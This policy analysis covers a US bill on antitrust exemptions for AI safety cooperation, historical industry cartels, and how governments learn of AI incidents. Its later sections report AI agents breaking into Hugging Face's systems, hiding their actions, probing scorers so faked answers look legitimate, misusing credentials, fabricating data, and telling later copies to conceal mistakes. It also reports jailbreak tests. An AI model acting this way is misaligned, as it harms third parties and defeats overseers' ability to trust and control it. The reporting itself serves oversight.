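The bill contains two exemptions. The information exemption would let firms exchange information or assistance (including software, data and staff) about a covered risk. Firms that receive help would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. This would add some legal force to restrictions like the Forum's, since a firm that used a rival's warning to improve its own product could lose its protection.

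The delay exemption would let firms agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for the delay.

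Under either exemption, a firm facing an antitrust case would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and "for the exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. The bill defines "exclusive" to allow other purposes if they are insubstantial. Putting the burden of proof on firms makes the exemption harder to abuse, but an honest firm might have to go through much of a lawsuit before the exemption protected it, so cautious lawyers might still advise against sharing.

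The attorney general could ask a court to stop conduct that breaks antitrust law. The exemption would not prevent this if the firms failed to prove their purpose, or if the attorney general showed that their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, a delay by American developers might give a Chinese company time to catch up and release a more dangerous model.

The article in Just Security argues that developers might also use the delay exemption to give the government more time with unreleased models. A presidential order calls for 30 days of voluntary access. A firm that offered 90 days on its own might lose customers to rivals that offered 30, but none would fall behind if all offered 90. This is a real competition problem, but Congress could solve it without an exemption by requiring 90 days from every developer.

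### Could the exemption shelter a cartel?

If three leading developers agreed to withhold their next models for four months because of a biological risk, each would keep selling its current model without a better one pushing the price down. The delay could be very profitable even if the risk were real. A court would have to decide whether profit was more than an insubstantial part of the purpose, and it may have little written evidence because firms with good lawyers seldom record such motives.

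Foreign competition limits how long such an agreement could stay profitable. Meserole has testified that American models' lead over foreign ones has shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones in cyber abilities by six to ten months in 2025 and by four to seven in mid-2026. Developers could perhaps stop for three months and keep most of their customers, but if they stopped for a year, they would probably lose them to outsiders.

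According to Just Security, the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. That is convincing for the information exemption but much less so for the delay exemption. The Justice Department would have to keep the firms' notice secret from the public and could use it only to seek an injunction. Customers cannot sue over an agreement they have never heard of. By contrast, partners in a joint research venture get their legal protection only if they accept a public notice.

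The bill's information exemption explicitly excludes price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of price information, but its delay exemption has no such list. A price-fixing deal would not qualify for the delay exemption anyway, because it does not limit AI in order to reduce a risk. It is less clear how a court would treat an agreement among several developers to deny a start-up access to their models, which they could describe as a limit on "use".

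An earlier version of the bill gave officials more power. Schiff and Banks filed it on 13 July as an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). It protected firms that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, while the bill of 23 July protects the agreement to delay itself. The amendment also let the attorney general seek an injunction against firms that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The 23 July bill dropped that ground, so if firms proved their purpose, officials could not stop a delay merely because it was keeping prices high.

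The bill's sponsors have said little in public about delays. A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, mentions only that companies could share threat information and assistance. It lists Google, Health-ISAC and the Law Reform Institute among the supporters. Readers might not realise that the bill would also let competitors agree to stop training a model.

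The Trump administration's phrase "moat-digging" refers to established firms using safety to keep out challengers. A testing standard that small firms could not afford to meet would keep them out more effectively than a voluntary delay, which binds only the firms that sign it and gives everyone else time to catch up. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulation before release, arguing that the major developers have already shown they lack the incentive to prevent harm.

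Congress could meet most of these objections by passing the information exemption alone. If it wanted to keep the delay exemption, it could limit how long a delay lasts and require the notice to be published afterward.

### What became of the bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often attach other proposals to it. The Senate ordered the amendment of 13 July "to lie on the table", meaning it could be considered later but had not received a vote. By mid-September a person familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that the legislation was part of the defence bill, although the story in Claims Journal called the odds of any AI proposal passing that year slim. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year.

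The House and Senate still had to agree on a common text. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version the full House had passed with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a new text of the defence bill, dated 8 December. The September reports predate this text, so they cannot show whether it kept the AI exemption. The bill had not become law by 8 December, so it had not yet given AI developers any protection.

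### European law

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their object or effect. An agreement is allowed if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they judge wrongly. The Commission's 2023 guidelines treat exchanges of future pricing plans as especially serious and treat voluntary standards that any firm can help to write more leniently. Sharing a jailbreak would therefore probably be safe in Europe too, but a joint delay would need a strong justification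 in both the EU and the United States.

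## When has an industry used shared knowledge against the public?

Governments have twice accused carmakers of using joint work on cleaner engines to avoid competing over them, in the United States in 1969 and in Europe in 2021. In the early 1970s, chemical makers learned together that vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, caused cancer in animals at levels workers could legally breathe, and they did not promptly tell the US authorities. A safeguard that stops companies from agreeing not to compete may do nothing to stop them from concealing a danger, and vice versa.

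### The US carmakers' smog agreement

In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that sunlight turns car exhaust into smog. The carmakers gave the problem to their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. In 1955 they agreed to exchange technical data on pollution controls and to license their patents to each other without royalties. They cooperated openly, and a Chrysler vice president said in a speech that April that companies could solve a problem of public interest faster by sharing what they knew.

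The most detailed account of what followed is a confidential Justice Department memorandum that Representative Phillip Burton placed in the Congressional Record (1971). Government lawyers wrote it to argue for criminal charges, so they picked the most damaging evidence, and the companies never answered it at trial. But much of that evidence comes from the companies' own minutes and letters.

In January 1958 the association's engineering committee endorsed "a single announcement and a uniform adoption date" for any device the industry chose. A company that solved the problem first would gain no advantage over its rivals, so it had little reason to spend money looking for a solution. A DuPont researcher who dealt with the carmakers concluded in 1962 that their only incentive was to barely solve the problem as cheaply as possible. The agreement also discouraged outside inventors. A carmaker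 that licensed an outsider's patent had to try to get other carmakers the same royalty rate, so an inventor in effect faced a single buyer.

About a quarter of a car's pollution came from the crankcase, the housing around the engine's crankshaft. In 1959 General Motors discovered that it could stop these fumes with a simple valve that military vehicles had used for decades to keep out dirt. The 1955 agreement did not cover crankcase devices, so General Motors could have fitted the valve and advertised it. Instead, the companies extended the agreement to cover them and fitted the valve to all their 1961 models, but only in California. An American Motors employee listed slowing regulation among the reasons for announcing the valve early.

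A Ford engineer saw no reason why every 1962 car in the country could not have the valve. But when officials in Washington asked for this, the association asked its members to pool reasons for refusing. A General Motors engineer told colleagues that the association was "specifically looking for problems that will justify a negative decision". The members fitted the valve nationwide on 1963 models, after Senator Maurine Neuberger threatened legislation.

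Chrysler had meanwhile found that it could cut exhaust fumes by adjusting the engine. One of its engineers told DuPont in 1961 that the other carmakers would punish Chrysler if it sought California's approval alone. Chrysler applied anyway in 1963, and Los Angeles County bought about 1,000 of the cleaner cars the next year. Ford then offered the county cleaner cars of its own. This is the best evidence that competition would have worked, since one large customer was enough to start it. But most private buyers were unwilling to pay for cleaner air, so competition without government pressure might have achieved much less.

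California law made exhaust controls compulsory about a year after the state approved any two devices. In March 1964 the carmakers' association announced that its members aimed to comply on 1967 models. Three months later the state approved four devices, all made by companies outside the car industry, and the carmakers soon found that they could fit their own systems to 1966 models. Ford had been preparing for the 1966 models all along, and an internal memo in June recommended that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture". The harm from smog was already well known in California, but the carmakers hid from regulators how soon they could reduce it.

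| Pollution control | Earliest models that could have had it, according to the accusers | Models that got it |
|---|---|---|
| Crankcase valve, California | 1960 | 1961 |
| Crankcase valve, nationwide | 1960 or 1962 | 1963 |
| Improved crankcase system, California | 1961 | Cars built from January 1964 |
| Improved crankcase system, nationwide | 1961 | 1968 |
| Exhaust controls, California | 1965 (Chrysler only) | 1966 |

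Most of these dates come from states and cities that later sued the carmakers and never had to prove the dates. If the dates are right, most of the delays lasted one to three years, far less than the 16 years the Justice Department said the conspiracy lasted. But the companies sold millions of cars a year, and each car stayed on the road for years.

### How the smog case came out and ended

S. Smith Griswold, who ran Los Angeles County's air pollution agency, said in a 1964 speech that ten years of cooperation had only guaranteed that no manufacturer "would break ranks". According to Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*, Ralph Nader, then a young lawyer, told Griswold that this might violate antitrust law and also briefed the Justice Department. In January 1965 the county formally asked the attorney general to act. The Justice Department had already subpoenaed the industry's records.

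A grand jury heard evidence for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), from the US District Court for the Central District of California. The Justice Department filed a civil suit in January 1969. The carmakers denied the charges and said joint research had sped up progress. Time reported Chrysler's warning that the case would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. That October the companies accepted a consent decree, a court order agreed between the parties. They admitted nothing, and had made clear that they would not settle if they had to admit wrongdoing.

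States and cities then asked the court to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to older cars. The judge in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) assumed there had been some agreement to delay but still dismissed their claims. He reasoned that antitrust law protects competition and cannot be used to clean the air. He also noted that the agreement to share patents was not illegal in itself. An appeals court had already rejected the claims for damages, so these states and cities received no compensation for the extra smog.

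Officials changed their minds about which part of the arrangement was harmful. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the original decree stopped the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed joint research again but still banned any agreement to delay installing the controls. For the next five years, companies also had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement with another manufacturer to restrict publicity about research.

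### The German carmakers' urea tanks

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Injecting more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but empties the AdBlue tank sooner. A carmaker that wants cleaner exhaust than its rivals must fit a bigger tank, which costs more and takes up more room, or ask drivers to refill it more often.

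Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held frequent technical meetings about this system between June 2009 and October 2014, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021). The companies agreed on the size of the tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, according to the Commission's announcement, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. They also shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each could then be fairly sure that its rivals would not clean their exhaust much better than the law required.

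In this case, the Commission complained that the companies had the technology to do better than the law required and had agreed not to compete over it. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports the Commission's view that this denied buyers the chance to choose less polluting cars. The case did not concern the software that Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests.

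Volkswagen was fined about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All three companies acknowledged their part in it and settled, though BMW had first contested the case (Autovista24, *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission*, 2021). According to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021), this was the first time the Commission had fined companies solely for colluding to restrict a technical development. The fines include a 20% reduction for all the companies, according to the law firm Kramer Levin.

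Volkswagen objected that the companies had never put what they discussed into practice and that no customer had suffered. BMW said the talks had not influenced its products. The Commission did not have to prove otherwise, because an anticompetitive aim is enough under EU law. Its decision therefore does not measure how much cleaner the cars would have been without the talks.

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong", in a statement quoted by EU Reporter. The Commission told the companies it had no concerns about them standardising the opening through which drivers refill the tank, discussing quality standards for AdBlue or jointly developing software to control the dose. This work helped the system function and left each company free to decide how well its cars would clean their exhaust, but agreeing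 on tank sizes took away much of that freedom.

The same distinction is useful for other safety pools. If AI developers had an understanding that none would test its models more thoroughly than the law requires, it would limit how much safety each provides, even if engineers reached it in a meeting about testing methods.

### The chemical makers and vinyl chloride

In the 1960s, factories making PVC plastic from vinyl chloride gas aimed to keep the gas's average concentration in workers' air at or below 500 parts per million. In 1967 the industry began to hear of workers with softened, numb fingers (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). The US trade body, the Manufacturing Chemists Association, commissioned a study from the University of Michigan. In 1970 the researchers strongly recommended a limit of 50 parts per million, but the industry rejected it.

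That year the manufacturers also learned that an Italian doctor, Pierluigi Viola, had found tumours in rats that had breathed vinyl chloride. He published his results in 1971. His rats had breathed about 30,000 parts per million, 60 times the workplace limit, so his study was weak evidence that the limit was too high. European producers paid another Italian scientist, Cesare Maltoni, to test lower concentrations.

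Representatives of American and European companies met at the association's headquarters in Washington on 14 November 1972. There they learned that Maltoni's team had found liver and kidney cancers in animals exposed to 250 parts per million, half the legal workplace limit. According to the European Environment Agency, the companies did not doubt the evidence, but a secrecy agreement prevented them from disclosing it.

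In July 1973 the association met the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the government's research agency for workplace hazards. In *Vinyl Chloride Research Program*, a confidential letter to the companies, Best (1973) reported that the presentation had been "well received and appreciated". Historians who have studied the association's papers say its representatives described their research plans but did not disclose the cancers Maltoni had found at 250 parts per million.

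The danger became public because workers died. The Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* describes three deaths from angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer, among men who had worked at B.F. Goodrich's PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky. The first died in September 1971, the second in March 1973 and the third about nine months later. The plant's doctor heard of all three deaths and told the company, then NIOSH.

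Only 20 or 30 Americans a year developed this cancer. At that rate, a plant with 1,000 workers should expect one case roughly every 8,000 years, so three cases in just over two years could hardly be chance. One company's records were enough to reveal the cluster because the disease was so rare. If doctors at PVC plants had known about the liver tumours in Maltoni's animals, one of them might have recognised the pattern after the second death.

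NIOSH heard about the deaths in January 1974, 14 months after the Washington meeting. Regulators cut the limit to 50 parts per million that April and to one part per million the following year. An earlier warning could have reduced other workers' exposure more than a year sooner. It would probably not have saved the three men, because this cancer develops slowly and the youngest had started at the plant 15 years before he died. The campaign group EWG says the industry also failed to warn beauticians, who inhaled vinyl chloride from hair spray.

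### The historians' dispute

In *Deceit and Denial* (2002), Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner used internal documents that had emerged in a Louisiana lawsuit to argue that the companies had deliberately misled the government. Chemical companies facing other lawsuits hired the business historian Philip Scranton, who in 2004 accused Markowitz and Rosner of misusing their sources and breaching scholarly ethics. The companies' lawyers also subpoenaed academics who had reviewed the manuscript for its publisher. Markowitz also had an interest in the dispute, as an expert witness for a worker who was suing the industry.

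The companies denied conspiring to hide the danger, and several points count in their favour. Maltoni had not finished his experiments, and the results belonged to the European companies paying for them. The American companies might have learned nothing if they had not promised secrecy. The basic suspicion of cancer was not secret either. *Vinyl chloride carcinogenesis* (Duck, 1975), a summary by a BP scientist, dates the first suspicions to 1970 and cites Viola's published paper.

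These points make a grand conspiracy less certain, but they don't excuse the companies' silence about Maltoni's results. Viola's paper gave regulators a reason to ask for more research, but Maltoni's findings were strong enough to justify lowering the limit at once. The companies could have asked the Europeans to let them warn NIOSH before the July meeting, which came eight months after they had seen the evidence.

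### Which safeguards would have worked?

ASIAS withholds names but passes on many of the hazards it finds, whereas the chemical makers agreed to keep the hazard itself secret. The usual worry that companies will be less candid if their information is disclosed hardly applied, because the evidence came from laboratory animals and did not embarrass any particular company.

| Safeguard | Carmakers' agreements | Vinyl chloride |
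|---|---|---|
| Government observer | Could have exposed the agreed dates and tank sizes | Would have heard the evidence in 1972 |
| Duty to report serious findings | Little use, because the harm was already known | The most direct remedy |
| Limits on use | Could have banned joint decisions about products | Harmful if they forbid warnings |
| Publication | Helpful but insufficient | Would have alerted workers and doctors |

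*An observer* has to see what the members decide. American officials knew from 1955 that the carmakers were cooperating, but they did not attend the 1958 meeting where the engineers endorsed a uniform date. Anyone who read the minutes would have found the endorsement. Companies can respond to being observed by keeping blander minutes and settling sensitive matters by telephone, so an observer is more useful with the power to question staff and inspect records.

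Regulators may also come to rely on the companies they oversee. Sass, Castleman and Wallinga (2005), in *Vinyl Chloride*, argue that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let the chemical industry help draft its 2000 review of vinyl chloride, which cut the estimated cancer risk tenfold. The industry's representative, Price (2005), in *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research*, replied that Sass and her colleagues had ignored recent studies supporting the agency.

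The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a chemical company to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance poses a substantial risk, unless it knows that the agency has already been informed. Maltoni's results would very likely have met that test, even though his work was unfinished. But the requirement depends on companies complying, and in 2005 DuPont agreed to pay more than $10 million to settle charges that it had for years withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon.

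Such a duty would have done little about the smog agreement, because regulators already knew about the danger. They needed to know which remedies were ready, and a law would have had to require that information separately.

*Limits on use* need an exception for telling the authorities. A rule against using shared research to coordinate launch dates or product features would have prohibited what both groups of carmakers did. But the chemical makers' secrecy agreement was also a limit on use, and it stopped them from warning people in danger. The Frontier Model Forum has not published its agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains such an exception.

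Publication would have helped most with vinyl chloride. It looks less useful in the smog case, because the carmakers' engineers already published a good deal. General Motors presented a paper on its exhaust system in March 1962 but did not sell cars with it until the 1966 models. Readers could learn that the technology existed, but not that the companies had agreed to wait for each other.

Other safeguards did more to end the carmakers' agreements. California's law let outside companies submit devices for approval, so the carmakers could not delay exhaust controls by saying they weren't ready. In Europe, Daimler could avoid a large fine by reporting the cartel. An American chemical company that broke the secrecy agreement in 1972 would have had no such reward, and would have risked losing access to Maltoni's later findings.

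## What can government bodies learn across AI developers that a consortium cannot?

A duty to report serious findings would have been the most direct remedy for the chemical makers' silence about vinyl chloride. AI developers now have such duties in California and the European Union, and institutes in Britain and the United States test several companies' models. Governments could therefore learn things that developers would not tell each other. But most of the testing depends on the developers' consent. Lawyers also disagree about whether the reporting laws cover the best-known AI incident of 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

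### What reaches the authorities

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run their own tests. Companies give them access to unreleased models by agreement. Incident reports are compulsory only for events that meet a legal definition.

| Authority | Is it compulsory? | What the authority receives | What other developers get |
|---|---|---|---|
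| AISI (UK) | No | Results of its own tests, some before release | Published trends and research |
| CAISI (US) | No | Results of its own tests, some before release | Some published evaluations |
| California | Yes, for "critical safety incidents" | A short report, plus summaries of some risk assessments | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York | Yes, from January 2027 | Reports of the same kinds of incident | Yearly reports from a new state office |
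| EU | Yes, for "serious incidents" involving the most capable models | Details of the incident and possible remedies | Nothing routine |

California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. According to its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES also asks developers for periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are useful for pooling because they arrive even when nothing has gone wrong. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts both the incident reports and the summaries from public-records requests. State officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the statute does not list rival developers among the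 recipients.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for these reports, such as five days for a serious security breach and 15 for serious harm to people's health. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*.

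The weakness of all these duties is that a developer decides for itself whether an event meets the definition, and the authority has no independent list of events to check against. The FDA had such a list for antidepressant trials. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Comparing safeguards across companies

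AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models since late 2023, so it can compare companies in a way that no single developer can. For example, its experts try to find a "universal jailbreak" for each system and record how long it takes them. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets a model to answer many different questions it is supposed to refuse.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested. Getting answers to questions about biological misuse took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later, roughly 40 times as long. A developer that tested only the first model might have concluded that no one could build good safeguards. The comparison showed that much stronger protection was possible, although a determined expert could still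 get past it.

Two models are a small sample, and the time needed depends on the testers. AISI's staff presumably became more skilled over those six months, in which case the safeguards improved more than the figures indicate. Developers also pay more attention to preventing biological misuse than to preventing other harms, so the result can't be extended to fraud, for example.

Private organizations can get access to many companies' models without a government. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and METR's pilot assessment covered agents inside four companies. METR found dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, a non-profit, assembled these cases with the companies' permission, and they cover a broader set of failures than any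 government has published.

Governments have a clearer advantage in the knowledge they can bring to a test. To judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, a tester may need classified knowledge that a company cannot lawfully hold. Anthropic therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter that detects worrying questions about nuclear weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium that could distribute the approach but lacked the government knowledge used to develop it.

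Government testers can also examine companies that a consortium leaves out. In September 2025, CAISI compared American models with models from DeepSeek, which is not a Forum member. When its testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But anyone could download R1-0528, so the Forum's members could have run the same test. CAISI is also not a neutral judge, because it is part of the US government, which wants American models to outsell Chinese ones.

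Most test results go first to the company whose model was tested. In 2025, CAISI found two new security weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A rival with a similar product would have benefited only if OpenAI or CAISI had given its engineers enough detail to look for the same weaknesses.

### Who learned of the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents began the main part of their attack on Hugging Face on 8 July, during an internal test of their hacking ability. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Most of these dates come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

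| Who learned | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Before 16 July | It detected the intrusion itself |
| Law enforcement | By 16 July | Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown party |
| The public, including other developers | 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| OpenAI | 19 to 20 July | An internal alert, then an investigation |
| The public again | 21 July | OpenAI accepted responsibility |
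| The EU AI Office | Date not public | OpenAI notified it |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It later admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The first warning came from the victim, Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that the company had stopped the attack on its own days before OpenAI made the connection. Hugging Face does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and reporting laws aimed at frontier developers would not have required it to report the attack. Whether a consortium or a regulator runs it, a pool that collects reports only from the companies that build the most powerful models can miss information that victims already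 have.

Hugging Face went to the police without knowing who had attacked it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If OpenAI had stayed silent, investigators might have spent months looking for a criminal gang. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but this does not show what it told them or when.

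### Why California did not require a report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that AI companies do not have to report every cybersecurity incident under SB 53. Neither official said which part of the definition the incident failed to meet.

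Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, work through the definition. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion caused nothing of the kind. The fourth has no such requirement, but it applies only if all of the following are true:

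- the model used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring
- this happened outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour
- the way it happened showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The law excludes tests meant to elicit the deception itself, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the sort of test OpenAI was running is therefore too simple. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met and think the third is the hardest to satisfy, because little money was lost and nobody was hurt.

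When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Researchers have since found that the agents did, which strengthens the case that the first condition was met. Snow spoke 16 days before that evidence came out. His conclusion may still be right because of the third condition, but the sequence shows a flaw in the law. A developer has to file a report only once it knows that its model was deceptive and that this made a catastrophe more likely, yet officials would need that report to prompt them to investigate those questions.

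California would have learned little from a compulsory report in any case. According to Arnold and Llerena, the law requires little more than the date and a brief summary. If the 15 days began when OpenAI found the evidence on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company's public announcement. New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so they have the same gap.

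California could still pursue OpenAI in other ways. Its attorney general opened an investigation, and the state sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which no consortium could demand. But it covers only one company's conduct, may take years, and gives lawyers at every other developer a reason to advise against disclosing anything.

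### What the EU was told

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but it is less clear that it had to. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that the event probably falls outside the EU's reporting rules because Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) takes the opposite view of this incident but warns that future ones may not be reportable.

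Two facts weaken the argument for an exemption. First, the unreleased prototype led the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, became a commercial product in Europe. OpenAI would have had a better case for saying nothing if the prototype had acted alone. Second, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company, although OpenAI had not meant to test them on one.

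OpenAI has since been more selective about what it reports. In September, outside security researchers revealed that in May its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious allegations. It had also filed no report about agents that took over a German-language website. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the website for weeks and said nothing.

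These omissions matter for pooling because an analyst with only OpenAI's formal EU reports would have counted one intrusion, below the threshold of three cases suggested earlier, and perhaps treated it as a freak event. A newspaper reader would have known of three possible cases at OpenAI alone, and of Anthropic's disclosure that its models had entered three organisations' systems during testing.

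Unlike a consortium, the AI Office can require companies to answer its questions. In October the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had sent companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story. If the companies comply, officials will be able to compare how two competitors monitor their agents. Other developers will benefit only if the office publishes or circulates what it learns.

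### What the voluntary investigation added

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident. The same day, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis, which OpenAI had requested and no law required. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's premises and also studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

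OpenAI first suggested that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood's most useful finding was that the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. A company could guard against answer theft by storing the answers more securely, but an agent that wants to fool its scorer may cause trouble in any automatically scored test, and every major developer uses such tests.

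The researchers also showed that about 700 agents joined the attack, which makes it hard to dismiss as the odd behaviour of a single agent.

But OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted the investigators to 18 days of activity ending on 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the failure. METR says OpenAI made no redactions important to METR's conclusions other than those noted in the report, so the main restriction was on the scope of the inquiry. OpenAI's own account also leaves out the exact instructions it gave the agents, which would help other developers judge whether their own agents might do the same.

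Other developers could read both reports, so in this case a voluntary process spread the lessons further than any compulsory one. That process might not have begun if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack. OpenAI's internal alert on 19 July suggests that the company might have discovered the intrusion anyway, but its silence about the German website makes it less certain that the company would have told anyone.

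### OpenAI's published incident reports

In September OpenAI promised to publish cases of "misalignment", such as agents acting without authorisation or evading oversight. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that the company will disclose an incident within six business days if it considers the case ready, and within 12 if the case needs a closer look. Complicated cases, especially those involving other companies, go on a slower track. The six-day deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but 12 business days take at least 16 calendar days. OpenAI decides when a case is ready and whether it belongs on the slower track.

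The first six reports all came from training or testing, and most describe behaviour that the state laws would probably not cover. One model found a credential, used it without permission, and then made up earnings figures. Another put files on the public internet to satisfy a request for a citation. In roughly 2% of its internal summaries during training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling later copies of itself to hide mistakes and invent missing data.

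That last figure is the most useful for pooling because another developer can search its own models' summaries for similar notes and compare the rate. An account of one stolen credential provides no rate to compare. OpenAI warned that the six reports are examples and do not measure how often its models misbehave.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

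OpenAI said decisions about AI development need evidence that outsiders can examine for themselves. In *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the framework a step in the right direction but said it remained internal and voluntary. OpenAI can change it, and no other developer has to follow it. Even so, the reports contain more about a developer's own failures than the Frontier Model Forum has published about all six of its members.

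### GovAI's case for wider duties

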